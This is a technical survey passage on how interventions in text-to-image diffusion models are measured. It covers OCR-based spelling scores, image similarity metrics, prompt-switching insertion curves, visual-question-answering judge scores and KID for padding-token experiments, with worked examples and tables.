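The main readout was a character-level F1 score. Precision is the share of the characters in the OCR output that belong to the word, and recall is the share of the word's characters that the OCR output contains. F1 combines them:

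F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers also reported the edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, convert it into a similarity that is easier to compare across words:

similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer string

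Suppose a patch should change "STOP" to "LOVE". The table scores six possible OCR outputs, counting repeated letters separately and ignoring spaces for F1.

| OCR output | F1, old word | F1, new word | Paired difference | Edit distance to new word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 4 |
| LOVE | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |
| LOVF | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 |
| EVOL | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4 |
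| LOVE SALE | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 5 |
| (nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

F1 ignores letter order, so "EVOL" gets a perfect score when the target is "LOVE", much as CLIP often gives a high score to a caption with its words rearranged. It also gives "STOP" some credit for "LOVE" because both contain an O. Edit distance handles both cases correctly, but it penalizes extra text so heavily that a blank sign scores better than "LOVE SALE". This affected the SDXL results, where the average distance on the sign prompts was 76. That is far more than the length of one word, so the OCR software must have returned long stretches of extra text for at least some images.

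### The paired difference in SDXL

Staniszewski and colleagues scored the pictures against both words, which makes it possible to compute a paired difference for the three chosen layers:

| SDXL | F1, old word | F1, new word | New − old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 0.354 | 0.206 | −0.148 |
| Patched | 0.194 | 0.324 | +0.130 |

The patch raised the difference by 0.278, from negative to positive. Of this increase, 0.160 came from losing the old word and 0.118 from a better match with the new one. Damage to the sign is unlikely to explain the better match.

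All four values are low, but SDXL spells badly, so even the word in its own prompt scored only 0.354. A word that wasn't in the prompt scored 0.206, presumably through shared letters. The patched score of 0.324 is therefore much closer to SDXL's normal spelling than to chance.

In another test, the chosen layers received a prompt with a different template and a different word. The written word changed, but the background still followed the original prompt. This control is especially useful for SD3, where the text vectors have already exchanged information with the image by layer 10 and could have carried part of the scene along with the word.

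The researchers also fine-tuned the three SDXL layers on pictures containing text, which improved the model's spelling without reducing the variety of its pictures. Fine-tuning other groups of three adjacent layers worked much less well, and in some cases made the model worse than the original.

### Scoring the rest of the picture

A good patch changes the word and leaves everything else alone. To measure changes outside the text, Staniszewski and colleagues compared the pictures before and after the patch using three older image measures. *PRECODE* (2021), a paper on privacy in machine learning, gives their standard forms. For two images x and y with n pixel values each, the mean squared error (MSE) is

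MSE = (1/n) · Σ (x_i − y_i)²

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same information on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, where L is the largest possible pixel value (usually 255):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(L² / MSE)

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. In each window, μ is the mean, σ² the variance and σ_xy the covariance:

SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)]

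The constants c₁ = (0.01L)² and c₂ = (0.03L)² keep the denominator away from zero. Identical images have an SSIM of 1.

Suppose a window of four gray pixels has values 90, 90, 110 and 110. The first change brightens every pixel by 20, while the second alternately adds and subtracts 20.

| Changed window | MSE | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 110, 130, 130 | 400 | 22.1 | 0.98 |
| 110, 70, 130, 90 | 400 | 22.1 | 0.39 |

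The first change keeps the pattern and the second destroys it, but MSE and PSNR are the same for both. *Estimating SSIM from MSE for DCT-Based Compressed Images* (2026) gives this as one reason PSNR correlates poorly with perceived quality. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) found that SSIM can also give unexpected or invalid results, even for pairs of real images. Researchers fitted later distances, such as LPIPS and DreamSim, directly to human judgments.

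A patch that does nothing gets a perfect score on all three measures, so they are informative only alongside F1. On CreativeBench with DeepFloyd IF, an older editing method, prompt-to-prompt, had an average PSNR of 96.84, compared with 31.05 for the patch. But prompt-to-prompt's F1 for the new word was 0.08, compared with 0.47 for the patch. A PSNR of 96.84 suggests that many of the pictures hadn't changed at all.

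### What happens when more layers receive the new prompt

In SDXL, the researchers also varied how many layers received the new prompt:

| Layers with the new prompt | F1, old word | F1, new word | New − old | SSIM | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.19 | −0.15 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 (layer 55) | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.08 | 0.92 | 17.63 |
| 2 (55 and 56) | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.90 | 22.27 |
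| 3 (55 to 57) | 0.19 | 0.32 | +0.13 | 0.90 | 23.38 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.33 | +0.14 | 0.89 | 25.02 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.34 | +0.15 | 0.78 | 53.83 |
| 70 | 0.19 | 0.34 | +0.15 | 0.72 | 65.98 |

Giving all 70 layers the new prompt is close to an ordinary run with that prompt, so the last row can serve as the clean run. Patching three layers then has a normalized effect of 0.28/0.30, or 0.93. Patching the other 67 as well adds only 0.02 to the difference but lowers SSIM from 0.90 to 0.72. In the sample pictures, fish disappear from an aquarium and Japanese characters appear on a robot's chest. Patching every layer would score best on F1 for the new word, and only the measures of side changes show how much more it alters the rest of the image.

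The row for layer 55 shows why both words are worth reporting. The paired difference rises by 0.07, but 0.06 of that comes from losing the old word. On its own, this layer mostly disrupts the old word without writing the new one.

The MSE values may understate the larger changes. An MSE of 66 corresponds to a typical difference of about 8 on a scale of 255, which is very small for pictures with visibly different contents. The two highest values in the paper's comparison of editing methods are 105.60 and 105.29. If a program stores squared differences as 8-bit numbers, the squares wrap around at 256, and the wrapped values average 105.5 when the differences are evenly spread. The match may be a coincidence, but it is safer to rely on SSIM here.

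One reason for the side changes is that a word in the prompt affects more than the lettering. Staniszewski and colleagues had SD3 draw an emotional young man holding a sign with an insult on it. When they replaced the insult with something milder in the prompt itself, a face classifier found less anger and more neutral expressions. Neutral expressions did not become more common when they made the replacement only in layer 10.

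The paper's claim that less than 1% of the parameters influence written text is stronger than these results support. Patching one layer shows that the layer can change the word, but it doesn't rule out influence from other layers. In SD3, patching layer 10 gave an F1 of 0.68 on the sign prompts, while a modified version of prompt-to-prompt, which isn't confined to one layer, reached 0.90. Prompt-to-prompt also changed the background more, with an SSIM of 0.58 compared with 0.74 for patching. Layer 10 is therefore the most selective place to change the word, but it doesn't fully control it.

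### The nearest thing to a vocabulary

In a language model, the logit difference compares two entries in a fixed vocabulary. Written words are the closest equivalent to such entries in a picture. They consist of characters from a small alphabet, the prompt specifies the correct text exactly, and a program can compare that text with the text read from the image without judging what the picture means. Errors are also informative, since "LOVF" is clearly a misspelling of "LOVE".

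The similarity is limited because OCR returns a string rather than a score for every possible word. Like a classifier's hard label, it can miss a patch that makes the new word only slightly more likely.

Text recognition can't measure the style of lettering, so Staniszewski and colleagues used CLIP to compare each picture with a description of the style. In SD3, they kept the written sentence fixed and tried to change its style to handwriting, neon, graffiti or comic lettering. Neither layer 10 nor any other single layer controlled the style. They needed to patch at least 7 of the 24 layers, which also changed the background. The change of readout could explain some of the difference between the one layer needed for the words and the seven needed for their style, but the sample pictures also show that layer 10 leaves the style as it was.

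Layout is easier to measure than style because a detector can locate each object. But the experimenter still has to decide how far over an object must be to count as "left", as in the 8-pixel rule for red and blue shapes. Comparing text doesn't require this choice, because two strings either match or differ by a definite number of edits.

### Readers that guess from context

All of this depends on the OCR software correctly reading the text in the image. Staniszewski and colleagues chose EasyOCR, which works from the text alone, because they noticed that multimodal models tend to infer words from the surrounding scene, even words that aren't there. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) calls such plausible but wrong readings "semantic hallucination".

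Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, tested fifteen vision-language models on 781 generated pictures with deliberate misspellings, such as "dolphiin" on a sign beside a dolphin. The models replaced the misspelling with the expected word in 8.45% to 58.51% of the pictures. Covering everything but the text with gray lowered the rate for GPT-5.2 from 29.58% to 11.01%, although the pixels of the text were unchanged. Blurring the text increased the rate for all fifteen models, so patches that leave the lettering indistinct may also cause more of these errors.

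Models also correct words when there is no scene to suggest them. Lee and colleagues scrambled words in plain documents, turning "problem" into "prbolem", for example. Traditional OCR never restored the original word, while vision-language models restored it at rates from 0% (Gemini-3-Flash) to 58.63% (olmOCR-2-7B). Because olmOCR-2-7B is a specialized OCR model, choosing a model labeled "OCR" doesn't guarantee a literal reading. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in Ancient Greek and Arabic. On text with altered characters, all five vision-language models strayed further from the displayed text than the traditional systems did.

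In a patching experiment, a reader like this can make a partial success look complete by reading "LOVF" as "LOVE". It can also be biased toward words that suit the scene. A good patch barely changes the scene, so averaging over more seeds doesn't remove this bias.

Traditional OCR can also miss malformed letters, such as letters with missing strokes. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that read text could detect these defects in generated pictures. On English text, three specialized OCR models had an F1 of 0, and GPT-5 had 0.17. The models either return the expected letter or skip the damaged text. A high F1 for the new word therefore shows that the letters are recognizable, but they may still be malformed.

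The choice of reader matters less when the text is clear. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) replaced PaddleOCR with DeepSeek-OCR and found similar error rates on generated pictures, most of which had legible characters. Patched pictures are more likely to contain half-formed words, and readers may disagree more on those. An experimenter who does use a vision-language model can crop the picture to the sign, which reduced the rate of replaced words to between 2% and 8% for the four models in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

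## Visual question answering as the readout: when a concept can still be inserted

A vision-language model can answer a question about a picture, such as "Is the person wearing spectacles?" This is called visual question answering (VQA), and a model used this way to decide whether a picture has some property is called a judge model. Its answers can serve as a readout for almost anything a question can describe, including many things outside a detector's 80 categories. The best recent judges also handle word order and attribute binding far better than CLIP. However, a judge's answers can reflect its biases instead of the picture, and those biases change from one version to the next.

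### Switching the prompt partway through

Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, used a judge to find how late in a run a model can still add something to the picture. The run starts with a base prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person". At a chosen denoising step, they replace the prompt with "a realistic photo of an old person", and the model finishes the picture. If the person comes out old, the switch came early enough.

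LocoGen gave a few layers a different prompt for the whole run. Here every layer receives the new prompt, but only from a certain step onwards, so the experiment shows when an attribute enters the picture but not which part of the network puts it there.

The judge is a small model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. It answers yes or no to a question from a fixed template, such as "Is there a [concept] in the image?" for animals or "Is the style of the image [concept]?" for styles. Concept Insertion Success (CIS) is the share of seeds for which it answers yes:

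CIS(τ) = number of seeds with a yes / number of seeds

Here τ is the point at which the prompt changes. It runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image), so a large τ means an early switch. Repeating the experiment at every denoising step gives a curve that is high for early switches and falls towards zero for late ones.

Sammani and colleagues tested about 800 descriptions, made by placing each concept in eight contexts. The concepts include animals, ages, clothing, actions, colors, weather and artistic styles. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev. Each curve uses 100 seeds. They chose this number by drawing smaller samples from a run of 1,000 seeds and checking when the curves became stable. With 50 possible switching steps, each model requires about four million images.

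### The latest switch that still works

Two crossing times, τ50 and τ70, summarize each curve. τ50 is the smallest τ at which CIS reaches 0.5, so it marks the latest switch that still works half the time. τ70 is the equivalent for a success rate of 0.7. The table gives the averages for accessories.

| Model | τ50 | Run completed at τ50 | τ70 | Run completed at τ70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.46 | 54% | 0.58 | 42% |
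| SDXL | 0.41 | 59% | 0.53 | 47% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.53 | 47% | 0.62 | 38% |

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, switching the prompt just over halfway through the steps still adds an accessory half the time. For a 70% chance, the switch has to happen about six steps earlier in a 50-step run.

A new prompt could add accessories later in the run than most other concepts. Style, time of day, weather, season and color needed the earliest switches, and their curves fell steeply after that. Age and gender were in between. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, physical traits had a τ50 of 0.69, so the switch had to come within the first third of the run.

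Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev generally needed earlier switches than the other three models. Both are rectified-flow models, a variant of diffusion that learns straighter paths from noise to image. Part of the gap could come from differences in the models' schedules, because τ measures position in the schedule, and two models can have different amounts of noise left at the same τ.

How late a concept could be inserted also depended on the context. In SDXL, switching the prompt could add a baby to a playground later than to a bus stop, and hospital scrubs to a person in a hospital later than to a person in the street. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, needed an early switch.

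Sammani and colleagues also inserted two concepts at once and asked about each separately. For four of the five pairs they show, including a coat and snowy weather, each concept's curve stayed close to its curve when inserted alone. The exception was "female" and "sketch". When inserted together, both could enter later than either could alone. So two concepts' effects on the judge's answers are sometimes roughly independent, but an experimenter can't assume that they are.

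### The same switches measured with CLIP

As a test of image editing, the same team switched prompts at points where the curves predicted a given success rate, and measured the results with CLIP. They used 88 pairs of prompts with 20 seeds each. One score compares the edited picture with the unedited one, and another compares it with the new prompt. A third, directional score compares the change in the picture with the change in the text:

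cos(f(edited) − f(base), g(new prompt) − g(base prompt))

where f and g are CLIP's image and text encoders. Like a paired difference, it measures a change relative to the old prompt.

| Predicted success | Similarity to unedited picture | Similarity to new prompt | Directional similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.934 | 0.213 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.889 | 0.224 | 0.139 |
| 70% | 0.835 | 0.234 | 0.168 |
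| 90% | 0.768 | 0.245 | 0.196 |

All three scores come from a different kind of model than the judge, and they support its curves by changing steadily in the expected direction. The ordinary CLIP score rises by only 0.032 between switches that should usually fail and switches that should nearly always work, while the directional score almost doubles. The drawback of switching early, shown in the first column, is that the rest of the picture changes more too.

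### What the curves leave out

A base prompt sometimes produces the concept by itself. "A realistic photo of a landscape" often produces mountains, for example, so mountains in the switched picture would not be evidence that the switch worked. Sammani and colleagues discarded seeds for which the judge already detected the concept in the unswitched picture. When too few seeds remained, they also steered the base run away from the concept.

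If we treat the unswitched run as the corrupted run, this filter sets its readout to zero, so CIS already equals the raw effect. But the clean run, which has the concept prompt from the start, may score below 1. The curves for "art" and "creative" started at only about 0.8, so a threshold of 0.7 is about 88% of the highest rate the model can reach for them, compared with 70% for an easy concept that starts near 1. Dividing each curve by its value at τ = 1 would put the concepts on the same scale.

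Some curves never reach 70%, so their τ70 is undefined. If a difficult concept drops out of one model's average but stays in another's, the averages no longer cover the same concepts. Reporting how many curves reached each level would show how much this matters.

The filter also affects the comparison between contexts. Many people in hospital pictures already wear scrubs, so the seeds that pass the filter there are unusual, while nearly all street pictures pass. The judge may also be more likely to report scrubs in a hospital, just as vision-language models report the expected word on a sign. The generator may be able to add scrubs later in hospital pictures than in street pictures, but the judge's bias would shift the result in the same direction.

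Sammani and colleagues checked the judge against other models rather than people. On six animals in Stable Diffusion 2.1, four judges from three model families gave closely matching curves. For "elegant", "art" and "creative", the smallest judge, SmolVLM-2B, answered yes less often than the others, although its curves had a similar shape. Rewording the base prompts shifted the curves slightly without changing their overall pattern. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on one model's quirks, at least for animals, but these checks would not reveal an error shared by all the judges. The most useful addition would be human labels for a few hundred pictures near the crossing times, where ambiguous pictures are most common.

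Even with a perfect judge, a low CIS shows only that the new prompt, at normal guidance strength, couldn't change the picture in the remaining steps. The paper calls a concept "locked" once the prompt can no longer change it, but stronger guidance or a direct change to the activations might still change it.

### Four ways to turn answers into a score

A single question is enough to check an image for one concept. To check whether an image matches a whole caption, researchers have combined the answers to multiple questions in several ways.

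Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, used the language model GPT-3 to write questions from the caption, together with the expected answers. For "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", these include "Is this a dog?" (yes) and "Is the dog wet or dry?" (wet). A second language model answers the questions from the caption alone, and the method drops those on which the two disagree. The score is the share that the judge answers as expected:

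TIFA = (1/N) · Σ 1[judge's answer to question i = expected answer]

Judges can give inconsistent answers, for example that a picture contains no motorcycle but that the motorcycle is blue. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (DSG; Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by recording which questions depend on others. If the answer to "Is there a motorcycle?" is no, the method skips the question about its color. Each question also covers a single fact, because a no to "Is there a blue motorcycle?" could mean either that the motorcycle is missing or that it is the wrong color.

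VQAScore, which Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, introduced, needs only one question for the whole caption:

VQAScore(image, text) = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '[text]'? Please answer yes or no.")

The score is a probability, so it is continuous, unlike a hard label. Lin and colleagues also trained their own judge, CLIP-FlanT5, in which the question can influence how the model processes the image. In many other judges, the image comes before the question, so the question can't affect how the model processes the image.

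Soft-TIFA, the scorer in GenEval 2, averages the probabilities of the expected answers to separate questions. Kamath and colleagues use the arithmetic mean to estimate how many details are right and the geometric mean to score the picture as a whole.

### One patched picture, scored by each method

Suppose the corrupted prompt is "a red car next to a white dog" and the clean prompt is "a blue car next to a white dog". A patch turns the car blue but makes the dog disappear. The table gives invented probabilities that the visual question answering model answers yes before and after the patch.

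| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a car? | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Is the car blue? | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Is there a dog? | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Is the dog white? | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Is the car next to the dog? | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Does this figure show "a blue car next to a white dog"? | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The first five questions give the scores for TIFA, DSG and Soft-TIFA, and the last gives VQAScore. A probability above 0.5 counts as a yes. The comparison omits TIFA's multiple-choice questions for simplicity.

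| Score | Before | After | Raw effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| DSG | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 0.77 | 0.56 | −0.21 |
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| VQAScore | 0.02 | 0.03 | +0.01 |

TIFA gives credit for a white dog that isn't in the image, while DSG does not if skipped questions count as failures. If skipped questions are left out of the average, DSG's score is 2/3 (0.67), which is higher than TIFA's, so it is worth stating which rule an experiment uses.

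The answer to "Is the car blue?" rises by 0.87, but none of the five scores shows that the patch changed the color. Four fall because the dog is missing, and VQAScore barely moves because the caption is wrong both before and after the patch. For an intervention, the individual answers are therefore more useful than any average of them, because the question about the target attribute measures the effect and the others measure other changes to the image.

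### How well the scores match human judgment

Early judges already agreed with human ratings better than CLIPScore did on whole captions. Hu and colleagues collected ratings from 1 to 5 for 800 pictures, and the rank correlation with those ratings was 0.60 for TIFA and 0.33 for CLIPScore. In *DEPICT*, Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) ran several of these methods on recent judges and proposed a score of the same name, which averages VQAScore with a score built from separate questions. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings on three sets of generated pictures. GenAI-Bench is the largest, with 9,600 pairs of pictures and captions.

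| Score | Judge or encoder | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 0.168 | 0.300 | 0.057 |
| VQAScore | CLIP-FlanT5 (original) | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.483 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 |
| DSG | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 |
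| DEPICT | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |

On GenAI-Bench, replacing CLIPScore with the original VQAScore made a much larger difference than any later improvement. DEPICT's lead over the best other method using the same judge is statistically clear on GenAI-Bench, but on the other two sets the confidence intervals for that lead include zero.

These correlations pool pictures of many scenes, while a patching experiment compares two similar pictures of one scene. Winoground is a closer test. Each of its examples has two pictures and two captions, and the captions use the same words in a different order. The CLIPScore row comes from Lin and colleagues, who used a larger CLIP model than the ViT-B/32 version. The other rows come from Ramos and colleagues, who used Qwen3.5-27B as the judge.

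| Score | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 27.8% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| DSG | 52.0% | 46.5% | 44.5% |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 75.8% | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| VQAScore | 83.2% | 82.8% | 75.5% |
| DEPICT | 82.2% | 82.8% | 74.5% |

VQAScore comes within six percentage points of the human result of 88.5% on the image score, which is the closest of the three scores to a patching experiment. A strong judge should therefore detect a patch that swaps the colors of a cube and a sphere, a change CLIPScore would probably miss. However, none of these tests includes patched images, so accuracy on blurred or half-formed objects is unknown.

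Splitting a caption into questions can lose the information about which attribute belongs to which object. When Ramos and colleagues wrote questions by DSG's method, 13% of Winoground's caption pairs produced the same questions for both captions. A judge's answers to those questions can't distinguish the two captions, even if every answer is correct. For the cube and the sphere, the questions need to be "Is the cube blue?" and "Is the sphere red?", not "Is anything blue?"

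### When the right answer is no

DSG and Soft-TIFA normally treat yes as the correct answer to every question, which Ramos and colleagues call the fixed-yes assumption. The assumption fails for captions that exclude something. For example, a language model may turn "a kitchen with no people" into the question "Is there a person?" The correct answer is no, but a yes raises the score.

The test used 5,914 photographs, each with one correct caption and three wrong ones. Captions were affirmative, negative or a mix of both. With Qwen3.5-27B, Soft-TIFA chose the correct caption 19% of the time, below the 25% expected by chance, while VQAScore chose it 85% of the time. When the correct caption was purely negative, Soft-TIFA fell to 2.6% and VQAScore stayed at 84.4%. VQAScore avoids the problem because its single question contains the whole caption, including the "no".

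Soft-TIFA fails partly because of the questions in this test. Ramos and colleagues told their question writer to phrase everything positively, then used the same questions for Soft-TIFA. If a question had instead been "Is the kitchen free of people?", the right answer would have been yes. Kamath and colleagues designed Soft-TIFA for GenEval 2, whose prompts mention only things that should be present, so assuming that the right answer is yes does no harm there.

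DEPICT's solution is to have the model answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the caption alone. If p_image and p_text are the probabilities of yes, and n_image and n_text those of no, the score for one question is

agreement = p_image · p_text + n_image · n_text

Agreement on a question is high if both answers are yes or both are no. DEPICT averages agreement over the questions, weighting each by |p_text − n_text|, so a question that the caption doesn't settle counts for little. This agreement score alone chose the correct caption 88% of the time.

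The fixed-yes assumption can reverse the result when a patch removes something. Suppose a patch should turn "a man wearing spectacles" into "a man without spectacles". The table uses invented probabilities for two questions. For the caption-only answers, the probability of "yes" is 99% for "Is there a man?" and 2% for "Is the man wearing spectacles?". Throughout the table, the remaining probability goes to "no".

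| Picture | Man? | Spectacles? | Fixed yes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Spectacles removed | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Picture ruined | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The successful patch has an effect of −0.47 under the fixed-yes assumption and +0.45 with agreement. The ruined picture doesn't benefit, because the answer to the first question shows that the man is missing. An experimenter who asked only about the spectacles would count both patched pictures as successes.

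Sammani and colleagues also measured removal, for instance by switching from "an old person" back to "a person". They asked about the concept directly, so the fixed-yes assumption didn't affect these results, but they found them harder to interpret than those for insertion. Concepts tended to become hard to remove early in the run. The researchers suggest that starting with the concept prompt commits the model to that concept. The base prompt also doesn't require removing anything, since an old person is still a person. Switching from "night" to "morning" is a different test, because the new prompt contradicts the old one. Removal experiments that use a neutral prompt may therefore underestimate how long a feature can still change.

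### Answers that don't come from the picture

A judge can give a plausible answer without using the image. Cho and colleagues found that when they asked the judge PaLI whether an image contained particular text, it almost always answered yes if the image contained any text. Its answers matched people's on only 13.7% of the questions about text, compared with 82.6% of those about whole objects. Across all prompts, it gave the three generators scores of 80% to 84%, while people gave them 59% to 66%.

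If the judge answers yes for every picture, patches appear to have no effect. If it answers yes more readily for some scenes, a patch that changes the background can appear to add an object. An experimenter can check for the first problem by asking the same question about a blank image and about pictures from unrelated prompts. Checking for the second requires pictures with a suitable background but without the object, such as pictures of hospital staff in ordinary clothes.

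Sammani and colleagues' design includes part of this check. If the judge had always answered yes, the filtering stage would have rejected every seed, and the curve could not have fallen towards zero for late switches. The shape of the curves therefore shows that the judge's answers depended on the image, but it doesn't rule out a bias that varies with the scene.

DEPICT's agreement score has a related weakness. The same model answers from the picture and from the caption, so a bias that affects both answers can look like agreement. Ramos and colleagues suggest using a different model for each, which requires running two models.

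### Results that depend on the judge

Changing the judge can matter as much as changing the method. The table shows Ramos and colleagues' results for VQAScore with six judges. The last column gives results for the test with negated captions.

| Judge | GenAI-Bench correlation | Winoground group score | Correct caption chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.462 | 19.8% | 50.6% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.623 | 31.0% | 68.4% |
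| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.695 | 66.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.698 | 75.5% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.723 | 76.7% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.659 | 63.2% | 79.2% |

The newest Qwen judge scores worse than the two before it in every column, so updating the judge can make a readout less accurate. A judge's correlation with human ratings is also a poor guide to how well it separates similar pictures. InternVL3.5-4B is only 0.07 below Qwen3.5-4B on GenAI-Bench, but its Winoground score is less than half of Qwen3.5-4B's. Winoground is probably the more relevant column for patching.

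Judges also become less reliable on pictures from newer generators. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen judges with VQAScore. Each judge's scores matched human judgments well for generators released before it, and less well for those released afterwards. Soft-TIFA's agreement with human judgments declined less, perhaps because short questions about single details are easier to answer on unfamiliar pictures. An old judge could therefore be a poor choice for measuring the effects of patching a new generator, even if the patch doesn't distort the pictures.

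A weaker judge may still rank generators in much the same order but show smaller differences between them. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) computed VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5, the original judge, and with GPT-4o. The trends were correlated, but CLIP-FlanT5 distinguished the generators less clearly. If the same happens with patches, a weak judge could still identify the most important layers but miss smaller effects.

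A second judge from another model family is an easy safeguard. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports Soft-TIFA from both Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B, using identical questions, which makes it possible to find the individual answers on which the judges disagree. Kamath and colleagues recommend judges with public weights, because companies can change or withdraw a closed model such as GPT-4o, making the measurement impossible to repeat.

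### Scores near 0 and 1

Judges are often very confident, which makes small effects hard to see. With Qwen3-VL-4B, most VQAScore values on the human-rated pictures were close to 0 or 1. DSG gave 31% to 41% of the pictures a score of exactly 1, so it couldn't rank those pictures. A patch that makes a blue car slightly less blue would barely change either score. Researchers can spread out VQAScore's extreme values by taking the log-odds of yes against no, but they can't recover the differences that DSG rounds away.

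Letting the judge reason before it answers makes this worse. When Ramos and colleagues tried it with VQAScore on Qwen3.5-27B, the correlation with human ratings on a subset of GenAI-Bench fell from 0.712 to 0.664, because reasoning pushed the probabilities towards 0 and 1 and produced more ties. On Winoground, where the judge only has to choose between two options, reasoning raised the group score from 75.5% to 78.2%. Reasoning may therefore help decide whether a patch worked at all, while direct answers are better for comparing effect sizes.

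The CIS curves average one yes-or-no answer per picture over seeds. This gives a success rate that is easy to interpret, but each answer is a hard label. Saving the answer probabilities too would take no extra runs and would show whether a late switch has no effect or moves many pictures partway towards the concept.

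## Measuring how far the image moved: padding tokens, LPIPS, DreamSim and KID

A judge model can detect whether the man in a picture is wearing glasses, but its answer doesn't show whether the street behind him also changed. An image distance measures how much two pictures, or two sets of pictures, differ in any respect, so it needs no caption, category or question. However, it doesn't show what changed.

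### Padding tokens in six models

Text-to-image models usually fill out short prompts with padding tokens to reach a fixed length, such as 77 tokens in SDXL or 512 in FLUX.1. Language models normally ignore padding, but an image model can process it like any other token. *Padding Tone* (Toker et al., 2025) used activation patching to test whether padding affects the image.

The researchers ran the text encoder on each padded prompt and on a sequence of only padding, to get blank vectors with no information about the prompt. They then generated images from the prompt tokens alone, by replacing the padding vectors with blank ones, or from the padding alone, by replacing the prompt-token vectors. If the padding-only image still shows the scene, the encoder must have stored information about the prompt in the padding vectors.

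The experiment covered six models and 500 prompts with 10 seeds each, so there were 5,000 pictures for each model and version. Toker and colleagues scored them with CLIPScore and with Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares two sets of pictures. To compute KID, an image classifier called Inception first turns every picture into a vector of 2,048 numbers. A function called a kernel then measures how similar two vectors are:

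k(a, b) = (a · b / 2048 + 1)³

If x stands for pictures from the full prompt and y for pictures from the intervention, then

KID = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

where x′ and y′ are other pictures from the same sets. If the sets have the same distribution, pictures are on average as similar to the other set as to their own, and KID is close to zero. The cube makes it sensitive to the spread and skew of the vectors as well as their average. Toker and colleagues chose KID over the better-known FID because FID assumes that the vectors follow a normal distribution and is less reliable on small samples.

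The table gives KID for the five models with reported values. A frozen text encoder is one that stayed fixed while the image model was trained.

| Model | Text encoder | Prompt tokens only | Padding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 (schnell) | Frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| LDM | Trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | Trained | 7.37 | 0.48 |

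KID is usually well below 1, so these values probably include a scaling factor, which makes comparing them with values from other papers risky. The contrast within the table is still clear. With a frozen encoder, blanking the padding hardly changes the distribution of pictures. In LLaMA-UNet, which uses a fine-tuned language model as its encoder, the padding alone nearly reproduces the usual distribution of pictures, but the prompt tokens alone don't. Most of the information is in the padding nearest the prompt. The average CLIPScore was 0.30 for pictures from the first fifth of the padding, 0.23 for the second fifth and 0.17 for the third.

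### What KID adds to CLIPScore

In LDM and LLaMA-UNet, blanking the padding lowered the average CLIPScore only slightly, so the images still matched their prompts almost as well. But the KID of 7.37 for LLaMA-UNet shows that its images differed from the model's normal ones. Someone using CLIPScore alone might miss this change and conclude that padding hardly matters when the prompt tokens are present.

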